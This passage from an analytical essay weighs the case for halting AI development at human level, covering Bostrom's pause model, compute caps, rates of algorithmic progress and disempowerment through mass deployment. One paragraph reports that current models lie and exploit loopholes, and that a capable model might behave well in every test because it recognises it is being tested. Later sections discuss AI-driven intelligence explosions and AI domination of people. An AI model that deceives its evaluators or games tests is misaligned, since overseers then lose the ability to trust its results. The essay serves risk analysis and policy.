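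The meaning of "human level" also depends on which humans AI is compared with. Aguirre compared it with an average person, and the AI Futures Project compared it with top human experts. So a treaty that banned "AI above human level" would leave governments arguing about whether they had already broken it.

It would make more sense to pick the abilities that matter and set a limit on each. The MIRI agreement's limit, the automation of AI research, might be reached while AI was still worse than people at many ordinary jobs. Aguirre would let a developer avoid the strictest liability by showing that a system clearly lacks high capability, generality or autonomy, as a self-driving car lacks generality. Such tests involve more judgement than a FLOP count, and companies would contest the results, so he also wants compute caps to back them up.

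### Bostrom's case for reaching AGI and then pausing

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developers should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before they deploy it widely. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until AGI exists, he says, safety researchers must work with weaker systems and theories they can't fully test. Once it exists, they can examine it in a confined setting, adjust it and use it to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress as a result, which he calls a "safety windfall".

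His model divides time into Phase 1, before AGI is available, and Phase 2, a deliberate pause after that. Phase 2 has four parts, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. In each part, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year. The last column below applies his rates to a system that would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if its developer launched it at the start of the pause.

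| Phase | Length | Yearly fall in risk | What happens | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | Researchers get their first access to the real system | 35% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | They work on harder problems, with help from advanced AI | 26% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | Progress slows to about its pace before AGI | 20% |
| 2d | No fixed end | 2% | Only fundamental research remains | Falls slowly |

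For phase 2a, for example, the remaining risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7)^0.3, or about 35 per cent.

Bostrom then looks for the pause that gives people alive today the best expected future, given that some of them will die of other causes while they wait. If AGI were available now and progress in phase 2c were 5 per cent a year, the best choice in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* would be to launch at once when the initial risk is 1 per cent. The best pause would be 3.6 months when the risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years when it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years when it is 80 per cent or more.

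Those three pauses end exactly when phases 2a, 2b and 2c end. Progress slows sharply at each boundary, so waiting longer stops being worthwhile. But Bostrom chose the lengths of the phases for illustration. If phase 2b lasted five years instead of one, the best pause could be years longer. His model gives good reason to think that a short pause captures most of the benefit if progress comes early, but it can't show that progress will come early.

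The model's optimal launch times also carry a lot of risk. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, the best time to launch is when there is a 26 per cent chance that everyone dies. If the initial risk is 99 per cent, the best time is after 6.3 years, when the chance is still 40 per cent. Waiting longer comes out worse because Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, most of whom will die within decades without a breakthrough in medicine. He leaves future generations for later work. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term potential could accept his whole account of safety progress and still reject his pause lengths.

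*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends shorter pauses when AGI is still some way off, because researchers will have already reduced the risk by the time it arrives. If AGI is ten years away and safety progress is 5 per cent a year, no recommended pause is longer than 1.3 years, whatever the risk today. In the paper's model, it is sometimes best to hurry. If AGI would normally take five years, safety progress before it arrives is 5 per cent a year and today's risk is 20 or 50 per cent, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years early. If today's risk is 80 per cent or more, hurrying would not bring the launch forward.

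The length of the pause also depends on death rates during it. If they fell to the level that Bostrom expects superintelligence to achieve, the pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for an initial risk of 50 per cent, and from 6.3 to 26.4 years for a risk of 99 per cent. So if human-level AI cured most diseases, his reasoning would support a much longer halt. But he thinks AI at about that level is more likely to raise death rates, through new bioweapons or a major war, than to lower them quickly. If death rates doubled, the pause for an initial risk of 80 per cent would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

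In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers learn by testing it. A system with a risk of 80 per cent fails a test 80 per cent of the time. Bostrom initially treats seven levels of risk from 1 to 99 per cent as equally likely, which makes the average 50 per cent. Passing the first test would lower the average to about 20 per cent, and failing it would raise the average to about 80. Researchers could then launch sooner or wait longer depending on the results, which is better than choosing a date in advance.

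Testing of this kind is a good reason to have the real system available, but only if the system can't fool the testers. The models that Scher and colleagues describe already lie and exploit loopholes. A more capable model might behave well in every test because it recognised that it was being tested.

A halt at human level would also leave researchers studying a weaker system than the one they ultimately needed to make safe. In Bostrom's model, researchers study the same system that they will later launch, because he deliberately doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence. Some of what researchers learned from the weaker system would carry over, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, the windfall from studying human-level AI would leave much of the danger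 of superintelligence in place.

### Whether stopping at human level is harder than stopping now

Advocates of pausing as soon as possible argue that stopping at human level would be much harder. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would lobby hard to go further. If it could speed up safety research, it could also speed up research into more capable AI, and probably to a greater degree, since improvements in capability are easier to measure. By then AI might also have changed society so much that today's plans would no longer work.

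Companies might resist a halt at human level even though it would cost them less than a pause today. They could go on selling human-level AI and would lose only the extra profit from going further, whereas a pause today would cost them both. But by then they would be much richer and more influential than they are now, and each would worry that a rival might continue. Their leaders would also have a strong motive to convince themselves that the risk of disaster is small, because the loss from stopping is certain and the disaster is only possible.

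The point about research is stronger. Today a secret project needs a team of experts, and inspectors can watch for them. If AI could do the experts' work, one person with a few chips might be enough. If someone had software as efficient as the brain, the 16 H100s that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored could run the equivalent of 16 human researchers on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's compute, 1,600 on his low estimate, and fewer than one on his high estimate. A chip limit that works well against today's AI might therefore be far too high once human-level AI exists.

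Disruption could help or hinder a halt. Many people already dislike AI, and if it took their jobs, they might demand that governments stop it. This is the best reason to think a late halt could be politically easier than an early one. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Still, anger about jobs might lead to a tax on AI or a ban on certain uses instead of a halt to more powerful models.

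Bostrom's figures can show how much depends on whether the late pause happens. If the initial risk is 50 per cent, ten years of research before AGI that cut the risk by 5 per cent a year would reduce it to 30 per cent. A 1.3-year pause after AGI would reduce it to 26 per cent, slightly lower and in about an eighth of the time. But if developers launched immediately instead of pausing, the risk would still be 50 per cent. The late pause is therefore safer only if the chance that developers fail to pause is below about 16 per cent. If research before AGI cut the risk by 10 per cent a year, ten years would reduce it to 17 per cent, and an early stop would be safer even if the late pause were certain.

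This comparison assumes that the early stop holds for all ten years, and it leaves out people who would die in the meantime. It also treats the two as alternatives, although governments could do both. Ten years of slower progress followed by a pause of 1.3 years would reduce the risk from 50 per cent to about 16 per cent, if the risk falls by 5 per cent a year for the first ten years.

How long a pause could last depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The United States alone could therefore sustain Bostrom's 3.6-month pause, and the two countries together could perhaps sustain his 1.3-year pause. Neither arrangement could sustain the 6.3-year pause he recommends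 for the most dangerous systems. A late stop without a worldwide agreement would work only if AGI turned out to be fairly safe already.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has promoted a plan to slow AI down first and stop it later. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, in which companies would advance gradually instead of racing in secret. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode about the plan, explain that it would pause AI development in the mid-2030s, at the level where AI outperforms top experts and is cheaper and faster than people. By then the economy would be growing so fast that countries would already be using tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. Only 8 per cent of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37.

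The scenario shows how much would already have changed before a halt at this level began. It also gives governments years of practice at limiting compute together before the halt, which they would not get if it were sudden. The halt could last indefinitely if researchers failed to solve alignment, and Kokotajlo himself doubts they will solve it in time.

### The case for a lower line

Aguirre would stop earlier than Bostrom would pause, because he thinks it dangerous to build a system first and judge its safety afterwards. Bostrom's plan requires developers to hold the most valuable product in history for months or years without selling it, having it stolen or using it for their own ends. Aguirre's plan requires them not to build it, which is easier to check because a very large training run is hard to hide. The drawback is that researchers would have to make AGI safe without having one to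 study. How serious this is depends on how much they can learn from weaker systems, and Bostrom's figure of 5 to 10 per cent a year is only a guess.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop lower still. As Bostrom describes their view, superintelligence would mean almost certain doom, and a brief pause would do little to change that. In his model, an eventual launch is still the best choice when the initial risk is 99 per cent, but that result depends on safety research making substantial progress, which they doubt. In a simpler version with no progress, the best choice is never to launch if the risk is 80 per cent or more. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a few months with a real AGI would cut the danger by almost a third, as phase 2a assumes, or barely at all. Experience with today's models can't settle this, because the question is about systems that don't yet exist.

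If nobody can say which view is right, there is a reason to prefer the lower line. Governments that stop too early lose some years but can raise the limit later, while those that stop too late may have no second chance. This reasoning is sound as long as they would in fact raise the limit. If a halt tends to become permanent, stopping too early could also go uncorrected, leaving humanity with less capable AI for good.

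Even a low limit on training could leave advanced AI in use. Scher and colleagues would allow continued use of existing models, including those trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so AI would stay at whatever level it had reached when the halt began. That level would rise with each year of negotiation, and an agreement designed to stop well short of human-level machines could take effect just after they had been built.

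## Whether freezing compute freezes capability

A fixed limit on compute would slow AI progress but not hold AI at human level. The best permitted models would keep improving as methods improved, and groups with far fewer chips would reach the same level a few years later. How fast this happens depends on two things researchers disagree about: how quickly methods improve today, and how much of that improvement needs more compute every year.

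### What each kind of limit leaves free

Governments could cap the compute in any single training run, freeze the world's total stock of AI chips, or freeze the performance of each chip.

A cap on training runs limits only the size of each run. Companies could still buy more chips and use them to train any number of models below the cap or to get better results from existing ones.

A freeze on the stock of chips would limit all of this, but companies could still do larger training runs. They could pool chips that now do other work, or let a run last a year instead of three months, which would quadruple its compute. The freeze would also have to cap total FLOP per second instead of the number of chips, since otherwise owners could swap old chips for faster ones.

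A freeze on chip performance does the least on its own, because factories could simply make more chips of the old design. Training performance per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). The compute behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), so most of that growth must have come from higher spending.

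None of these limits stops people from finding better methods.

### How long a smaller group needs to catch up

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress, which is the development of methods that reach the same performance with less compute. If methods become three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does what used to take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so effective compute triples even though the chips are the same.

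Suppose governments cap training runs at the amount of compute that now produces human-level AI. A group with a tenth of that compute can match the capped level once methods are ten times as efficient, and a group with a hundredth needs them to be a hundred times as efficient. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

years = log(gap) ÷ log(g)

where the gap is 10 or 100. The three yearly gains below come from published estimates.

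| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with 10% of the capped compute | Wait with 1% of the capped compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

By the time the group with a tenth of the compute reached human level, a developer at the cap would have ten times the effective compute it started with, and its models would be above the level at which the cap was meant to keep them.

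### Where the rates come from

The threefold rate is a historical estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It includes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later stages, including those that produce reasoning models. Scher and colleagues still use it to explain why their agreement restricts research.

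The sixfold rate dates from December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then looked at families of models that a developer had trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute, which showed how far compute alone raises the score. They attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. In symbols,

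capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from only twelve models in Meta's Llama series. Their estimates of the yearly gain ranged from 1 to 50 times, depending on which Llama family they used. The group with a tenth of the capped compute would catch up in seven months if the gain were 50 times, but never if it were 1. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was nine times a year.

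On their scale, the best models have gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute were frozen but research continued at its present pace, better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year, so progress would slow by a little under half.

The highest rate in the table comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). It tracks the least training compute that any developer had used to reach a given score, from 2023 to 2025. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. In one example from the post, a Qwen model beat a predecessor released seven and a half months earlier while using about a tenth of the training compute.

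A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that estimates for individual score levels ranged from about 1× to more than 19,000×, which suggests the method is unreliable. Newer models may also have been trained more heavily for the tests, and reasoning models make up for less training by using more compute when they answer. Even so, the commenter agreed that 3× per year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

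Unlike the other two estimates, the post measures how fast followers catch up with a leader. Catching up is faster than advancing the frontier because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on a large one's answers. The post's rate is therefore the right one for a small group trying to match the capped level. The estimates by Ho and colleagues are a better guide for developers at the cap, who have nobody ahead of them to copy. A halt at human level would leave the leading models in use, so followers could keep learning from them.

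### Whether methods would keep improving during a freeze

All these rates come from years when compute was growing fast. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a freeze might also slow the search for better methods.

Gundlach and colleagues give the best reason to expect this. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade, and most made little difference. Two had effects that grew with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data. Together, the two account for 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that the total gain since 2012 is 3,360 times at the scale of leading models in 2023, but perhaps only 20 times for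 a very small run of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

If this is right, a group with 1 per cent of the capped compute benefits less from new methods than the largest users under the cap, and the waits in the table are too short. Gundlach and colleagues also argue that limits on compute could slow the discovery of new methods, because an idea that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had treated this dependence on scale as negligible. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments on tiny models and extrapolated to much larger ones, and they did not study the reasoning models that appeared after 2023.

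Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He catalogued 36 innovations in the pretraining of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no calculation in total because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some needed many chips at once for a short test.

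His figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute the research used, though researchers who were short of chips would waste less. He also found that the compute used per innovation was growing about 2.5 times a year. If new ideas need that much more compute, a freeze would hold back research more each year. But researchers may have used more compute just because they had more.

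The transformer fits both accounts. Its inventors trained it on one machine with eight chips, and its advantage grew as others scaled it up. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* nonetheless reports a review that found the largest past advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Under a freeze, researchers would still have every chip that existed when it began, enough to test any idea up to the permitted scale. They would mainly miss ideas that help only above that scale, which would not make permitted models more capable.

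The AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. The run below uses Kokotajlo's assumptions. An automated coder is an AI that can take over an AI company's programming work.

| Growth in compute for AI training and experiments | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 2030 | 2031 |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 2035 |
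| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well after 2044 |

Under the model's assumptions, ten times the compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive, while a hundred times as many programmers would only double its productivity. About 70 per cent of the growth in research effort then comes from compute, and a freeze removes that share. The effect builds up slowly because a freeze stops new chips from arriving but takes none away. A freeze in 2027 therefore delays the automated coder by nine years, but one in 2029, when companies have many more chips and are close to building it, delays it by only about one.

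These numbers come from a quick calculation with an unreleased version of the model and depend heavily on its assumptions about research, but they are still evidence against stopping late. In the 2029 run, superintelligence arrives about four years after the automated coder even though compute has stopped growing, compared with 16 months if compute keeps growing. A freeze that began only at human level would probably delay superintelligence by less.

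### When machines do the research

If compute were halted at human level, AI systems could still search for better methods themselves, perhaps so fast that the fixed compute would hardly matter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* warns that if such an explosion is possible, hardware limits would not prevent it. Sceptics reply that even millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips to run their experiments.

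Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, works through this objection with a standard formula from economics:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of progress, K is compute, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and ρ measures how well thinking can substitute for compute. Y, K and L all start at 1. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, Y cannot rise above (½)^(1/ρ), even with unlimited thinking.

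| ρ | Maximum speed with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | No maximum |

Critics at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, pointed to a ρ of −0.4 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. Davidson thinks that AI research is more flexible and that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing studies measured the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones, and covered much smaller increases in labour than AI researchers would bring. Researchers can also run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early. As methods improve, each experiment takes less compute, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.

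Davidson argues that progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the largest models grew faster than the supply of chips and the world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments near their size. This is his reply to the critics, who might say that only experiments near that size count. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

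That estimate rests largely on his judgement that a low maximum speed is implausible, and there is little direct evidence. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how well thinking substitutes for compute in AI research and got opposite answers from two models. Researchers could replace compute with thinking fairly easily in one model, but hardly at all in the other, which accounted for the growing amount of compute that frontier experiments need.

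But a halt can fail without an explosion. Even at the sceptics' value of −0.4, research could run up to six times as fast as today. With a threefold yearly gain at today's pace, a group with a tenth of the capped compute would catch up in about two years. At six times that pace, it would take about four months, though progress would slow as good ideas became harder to find.

Economists have tried to work out whether progress would speed up or die away if compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model better AI as making research more productive, though each improvement may also make the next one harder to find. They call the combined strength of these effects the total elasticity. Progress accelerates if it is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

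For example, suppose the total elasticity is 0.5 and efficiency is growing sixfold a year when a freeze begins. Each fourfold improvement then halves the rate of growth. A tenfold gain takes 2.4 years instead of 1.3, and a hundredfold gain takes 10 years instead of 2.6. A freeze would be worth much more in that case than the constant rates in the first table imply.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate by itself. They put the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9 per cent, so progress would probably slow after a freeze today. But they find that this feedback has been getting stronger, and it could pass the threshold before AI reached human level. A halt at human level would then fail, though an earlier one might have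 worked.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth beyond human level would be explosive. He argues that the singularity hypothesis requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people, and that a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026.

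Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of hardware research fell 18-fold, and Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, held only because companies put vastly more money and people into that research. AI progress has also been kept going by growing inputs, and a compute freeze would stop one of them from growing.

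This is a good argument against expecting a sudden leap, but a halt meant to last for decades has to stop slow growth too. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years. He counts neither as an explosion, but over a 50-year halt the faster rate would take machines far beyond human level, while the slower one would less than triple their intelligence.

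### Why a halt might make a later jump worse

During a halt, companies may keep making chips, and researchers may keep finding better methods that nobody is allowed to use at full scale. This backlog of unused hardware or methods is called an overhang. When the limit ends, a developer can combine the chips and methods in a single large run. People would then face years' worth of change in a few months, with less chance to adapt. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic and broadly favours restraint, lists overhang among the ways restraint could do harm.

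The size of the jump depends on what governments freeze. Suppose a halt lasts five years, methods become three times as efficient each year, chips give 1.3 times as much performance per dollar each year, and spending on the largest run stays the same. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of its level when the halt began.

| Limit | Allowed at the end of the halt | Possible once the limit ends | Jump |
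|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training runs | 243 | 900 | 3.7 times |
| Cap that falls as methods improve | 1 | 900 | 900 times |
| Falling cap, with chips frozen | 1 | 243 | 243 times |
| Chips frozen, no other limit | 243 | 243 | None |
| Chips and methods both frozen | 1 | 1 | None |

Under a fixed cap, capability jumps only a little when the halt ends, because most of the growth has already happened by then. A falling cap holds capability still during the halt, but nearly all of the growth then arrives when the cap ends. Only freezing both chips and methods prevents both growth during the halt and a large jump afterward.

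Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hardware overhang argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the supplement to their book. The older version they address held that developers should build AI as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's chips. According to this argument, no breakthrough could then release thousands of powerful AIs at once, and society would have time to adjust.

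They answer that racing would not prevent a jump in capability. An AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might be clever enough to invent methods for running a thousand better AIs on the same chips. They think there is plenty of room for such gains in efficiency, since a person uses only about as much power as a large light bulb. And if training takes most of the compute, those chips can run many copies of the AI as soon as training ends. They also don't see how a steady supply of smarter machines would teach anyone to make them safe. They note that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

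Altman's conduct is weak evidence about whether the overhang argument is right. The other points show that capability could also jump suddenly without a halt, so overhang is a poor reason to race. But they don't rule out a larger jump after a halt.

The danger of that jump would depend mostly on how the halt ends. If governments chose to raise the limit, they could triple it every six months, which would spread even a 900-fold increase over about three years, and they could stop if something went wrong. If the agreement collapsed, everyone could use the backlog at once, and each country would have a reason to do so before its rivals.

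### Lowering the cap and restricting research

Governments could lower the compute cap to compensate as AI methods improve. *The Closing Window* explains that they would have to do this once developers could train a dangerous model with less than the permitted compute. They would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips.

If methods improved threefold each year, the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years and 2 × 10¹⁹ after ten to keep capability fixed. The ten-year figure is less than the 4 × 10¹⁹ that Barnett estimates the experiments behind the original 2017 transformer took in total. The allowance of 16 unmonitored H100 chips would shrink to one chip after two and a half years, or after one year if methods improved 16-fold each year. *The Closing Window* predicts that limits on compute will become unworkable by the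 time one consumer graphics chip can train a dangerous model.

Governments would also have to know how fast methods were improving. If they cut the cap to a third each year while methods improved sixfold, permitted models would have 32 times the intended effective compute after five years. They could lower the cap faster to be safe, but that would ban more harmless work and create a larger overhang. A falling cap can therefore extend a halt by some years but can't sustain it for decades unless progress in methods also slows.

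That is the case for restricting research into better methods. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea but see no way around it. A sudden breakthrough might weaken the agreement without the warning that steady progress would give. *The Closing Window* concludes that a halt of more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

An imperfect ban could still help a great deal. If it cut the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, a group with a tenth of the capped compute would need 5.7 years to catch up instead of 2.1, and a group with a hundredth would need 11.4 instead of 4.2. But inspectors could not rely on tracking chips to enforce the ban, because half of the innovations Barnett studied needed eight chips or fewer.

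A ban on new algorithms might also miss much of the progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the recent gains in efficiency may have come from better training data. A ban broad enough to cover data would affect many more people, including some who did not intend to make AI more capable.

Human-level machines would make any such ban harder to enforce, because monitoring the few people able to advance the frontier would no longer be enough.

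## Whether human-level AI could still displace people

Even if the cap works and no AI system ever solves problems better than a capable person, people could still lose control of their future, because owners could run millions of these systems at once and come to rely on them instead of on people. The outcome depends more on how many systems there are, how fast they run and what people let them do without approval than on how clever each one is.

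*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future, which could happen even if everyone lives comfortably.

### Advantages that remain at human level

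It takes decades to raise and train a surgeon or an engineer. Once a developer has trained one AI engineer, it can run as many copies as it has chips for and pass on what one copy learns to all the others. Each copy can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so one copy can do the work of more than four people.

Speed is harder to judge. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that microprocessors operate at least a million times faster than neurons. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would have about 11 days to consider each second of a conversation. But a neural network needs an enormous number of chip operations for each step of thought, so comparing chips with neurons greatly overstates the AI's advantage. An owner can use the same chips to run many copies at about human speed or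 fewer copies faster. There is a limit to this speedup, because each step has to wait for the one before.

A limit on the ability of each AI system doesn't limit what a group of them can do. A few thousand engineers can design an airliner that none of them could design alone. A million copies of an AI that matches a good engineer might outperform any company, although no single copy would be superhuman. They would be less capable than a million different engineers, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Hendrycks notes that varied groups make better decisions than uniform ones.

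### How many human-level minds the world's chips could run

The world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which compiled company reports and analysts' estimates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to January 2026. Capacity has since grown about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. At that rate, the stock would reach about 39 million H100-equivalents in January 2027.

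Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. The number of brain-equivalents is this speed times the number of chips, divided by Carlsmith's estimates for the brain. Aguirre's rounder conversion is half Epoch's figure and would halve the counts below. The last column multiplies the 2027 figure by 4.4 because machines can work around the clock.

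| Estimate for one brain, in FLOP per second | Brain-equivalents, January 2026 | Brain-equivalents, January 2027 | Full-time workers matched, January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10¹³) | 3 billion | 8 billion | 34 billion |
| Central (10¹⁵) | 30 million | 77 million | 340 million |
| High (10¹⁷) | 300,000 | 770,000 | 3.4 million |

The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers. On the central estimate, the chips could do about 9 per cent as much work as all of them. On the low estimate, the chips could do nine times as much work as the whole workforce, and on the high estimate about a thousandth as much. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, which a cap on training runs would not prevent, it would match the human workforce in mid-2029 on the central estimate and in 2034 on the high one.

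The largest omission is software efficiency. The sum assumes that AI programs are as efficient as the brain. If human-level AI needed a hundred times as much compute as a brain does, the figure in the central row would fall to the one in the high row. The sum also leaves out the bodies AI would need to do the manual work that many people do.

Other omissions matter less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance differs from the specification, that some delivered chips are not yet running, and that its estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way. This uncertainty is small compared with the 10,000-fold range in the estimates for the brain. Owners also need some of their chips for training, but they would copy the best worker for each job instead of an average one.

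The same figures give a rough idea of cost. An H100 chip cost about $31,000 in 2025. If it lasts four years and uses $1,000 of electricity a year, it costs about $9,000 a year to own and run, excluding the building and staff. On the central estimate, it does the work of almost nine full-time employees, for about $1,000 each per year. On the high estimate, the equivalent of one employee costs about $100,000 a year. Depending on the estimate, machines might undercut nearly everybody in a rich country or only the best-paid professionals.

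### Losing work to machines

AI could replace workers without being superintelligent. A firm replaces an employee when a machine does the job well enough for less money, and its competitors then have to do the same or charge more. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that replacement by AI differs from earlier automation. Calculators took over arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sums to do, and displaced workers could move to tasks that machines couldn't perform. AI that matches people at most intellectual work would leave far fewer of those tasks.

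They also expect people to respond to AI before it can do the work. A student who thinks AI will soon do legal research has less reason to learn it, and a law firm has less reason to teach it. The resulting shortage of trained people then makes AI more necessary. Governments may unintentionally speed up the change, because employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but face few such costs when they use AI.

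The best reply comes from the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the total amount of AI is limited (summarised in Mohseni, 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*). Suppose an hour of AI time could produce $100 worth of drug research or do two hours of a bookkeeper's work. Using AI for one hour of bookkeeping would mean giving up $50 of research, so it would make sense to hire a person at any wage up to $50 an hour. If AI became so plentiful that another hour of it was worth only $2, the same bookkeeper could earn no more than $1 an hour.

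Smith's reply depends on compute being scarce, and a freeze on the number of chips would make it scarce. Firms would bid up the price of compute, and the $1,000 machine employee would become much more expensive. A cap on training runs would not have this effect. Smith allows an exception for a world that can turn energy into ever more computing, where it could be profitable to starve people to make more AI. A halt that lets chip production continue would move towards that exception, unlike a freeze on the number of chips.

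Labour data do not yet show whether human-level AI would displace people. Kulveit and colleagues report from national accounts that labour's share of American output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. Workers kept their share through electrification and computers, but those technologies never threatened to replace most thinking. Steady wages in the next few years would also be little reassurance, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the first years of automation and then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

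Evidence on adoption is more direct, but it covers the supply of machine labour, not how many jobs it has replaced. Epoch AI combined its chip sales data with an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed. It found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. The table above may therefore understate how fast usable machine labour is growing. But companies can own this capacity and still find their agents too unreliable to replace anyone.

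People could also lose their jobs without losing their livelihoods. Those who own shares in AI companies could live well without working, and governments could tax AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities. This second outcome is much less likely if the chip stock is frozen. AI used tens of gigawatts in mid-2026, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is around one per cent of the world's electricity, and a fixed number of chips would not need much more.

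### Losing influence over institutions

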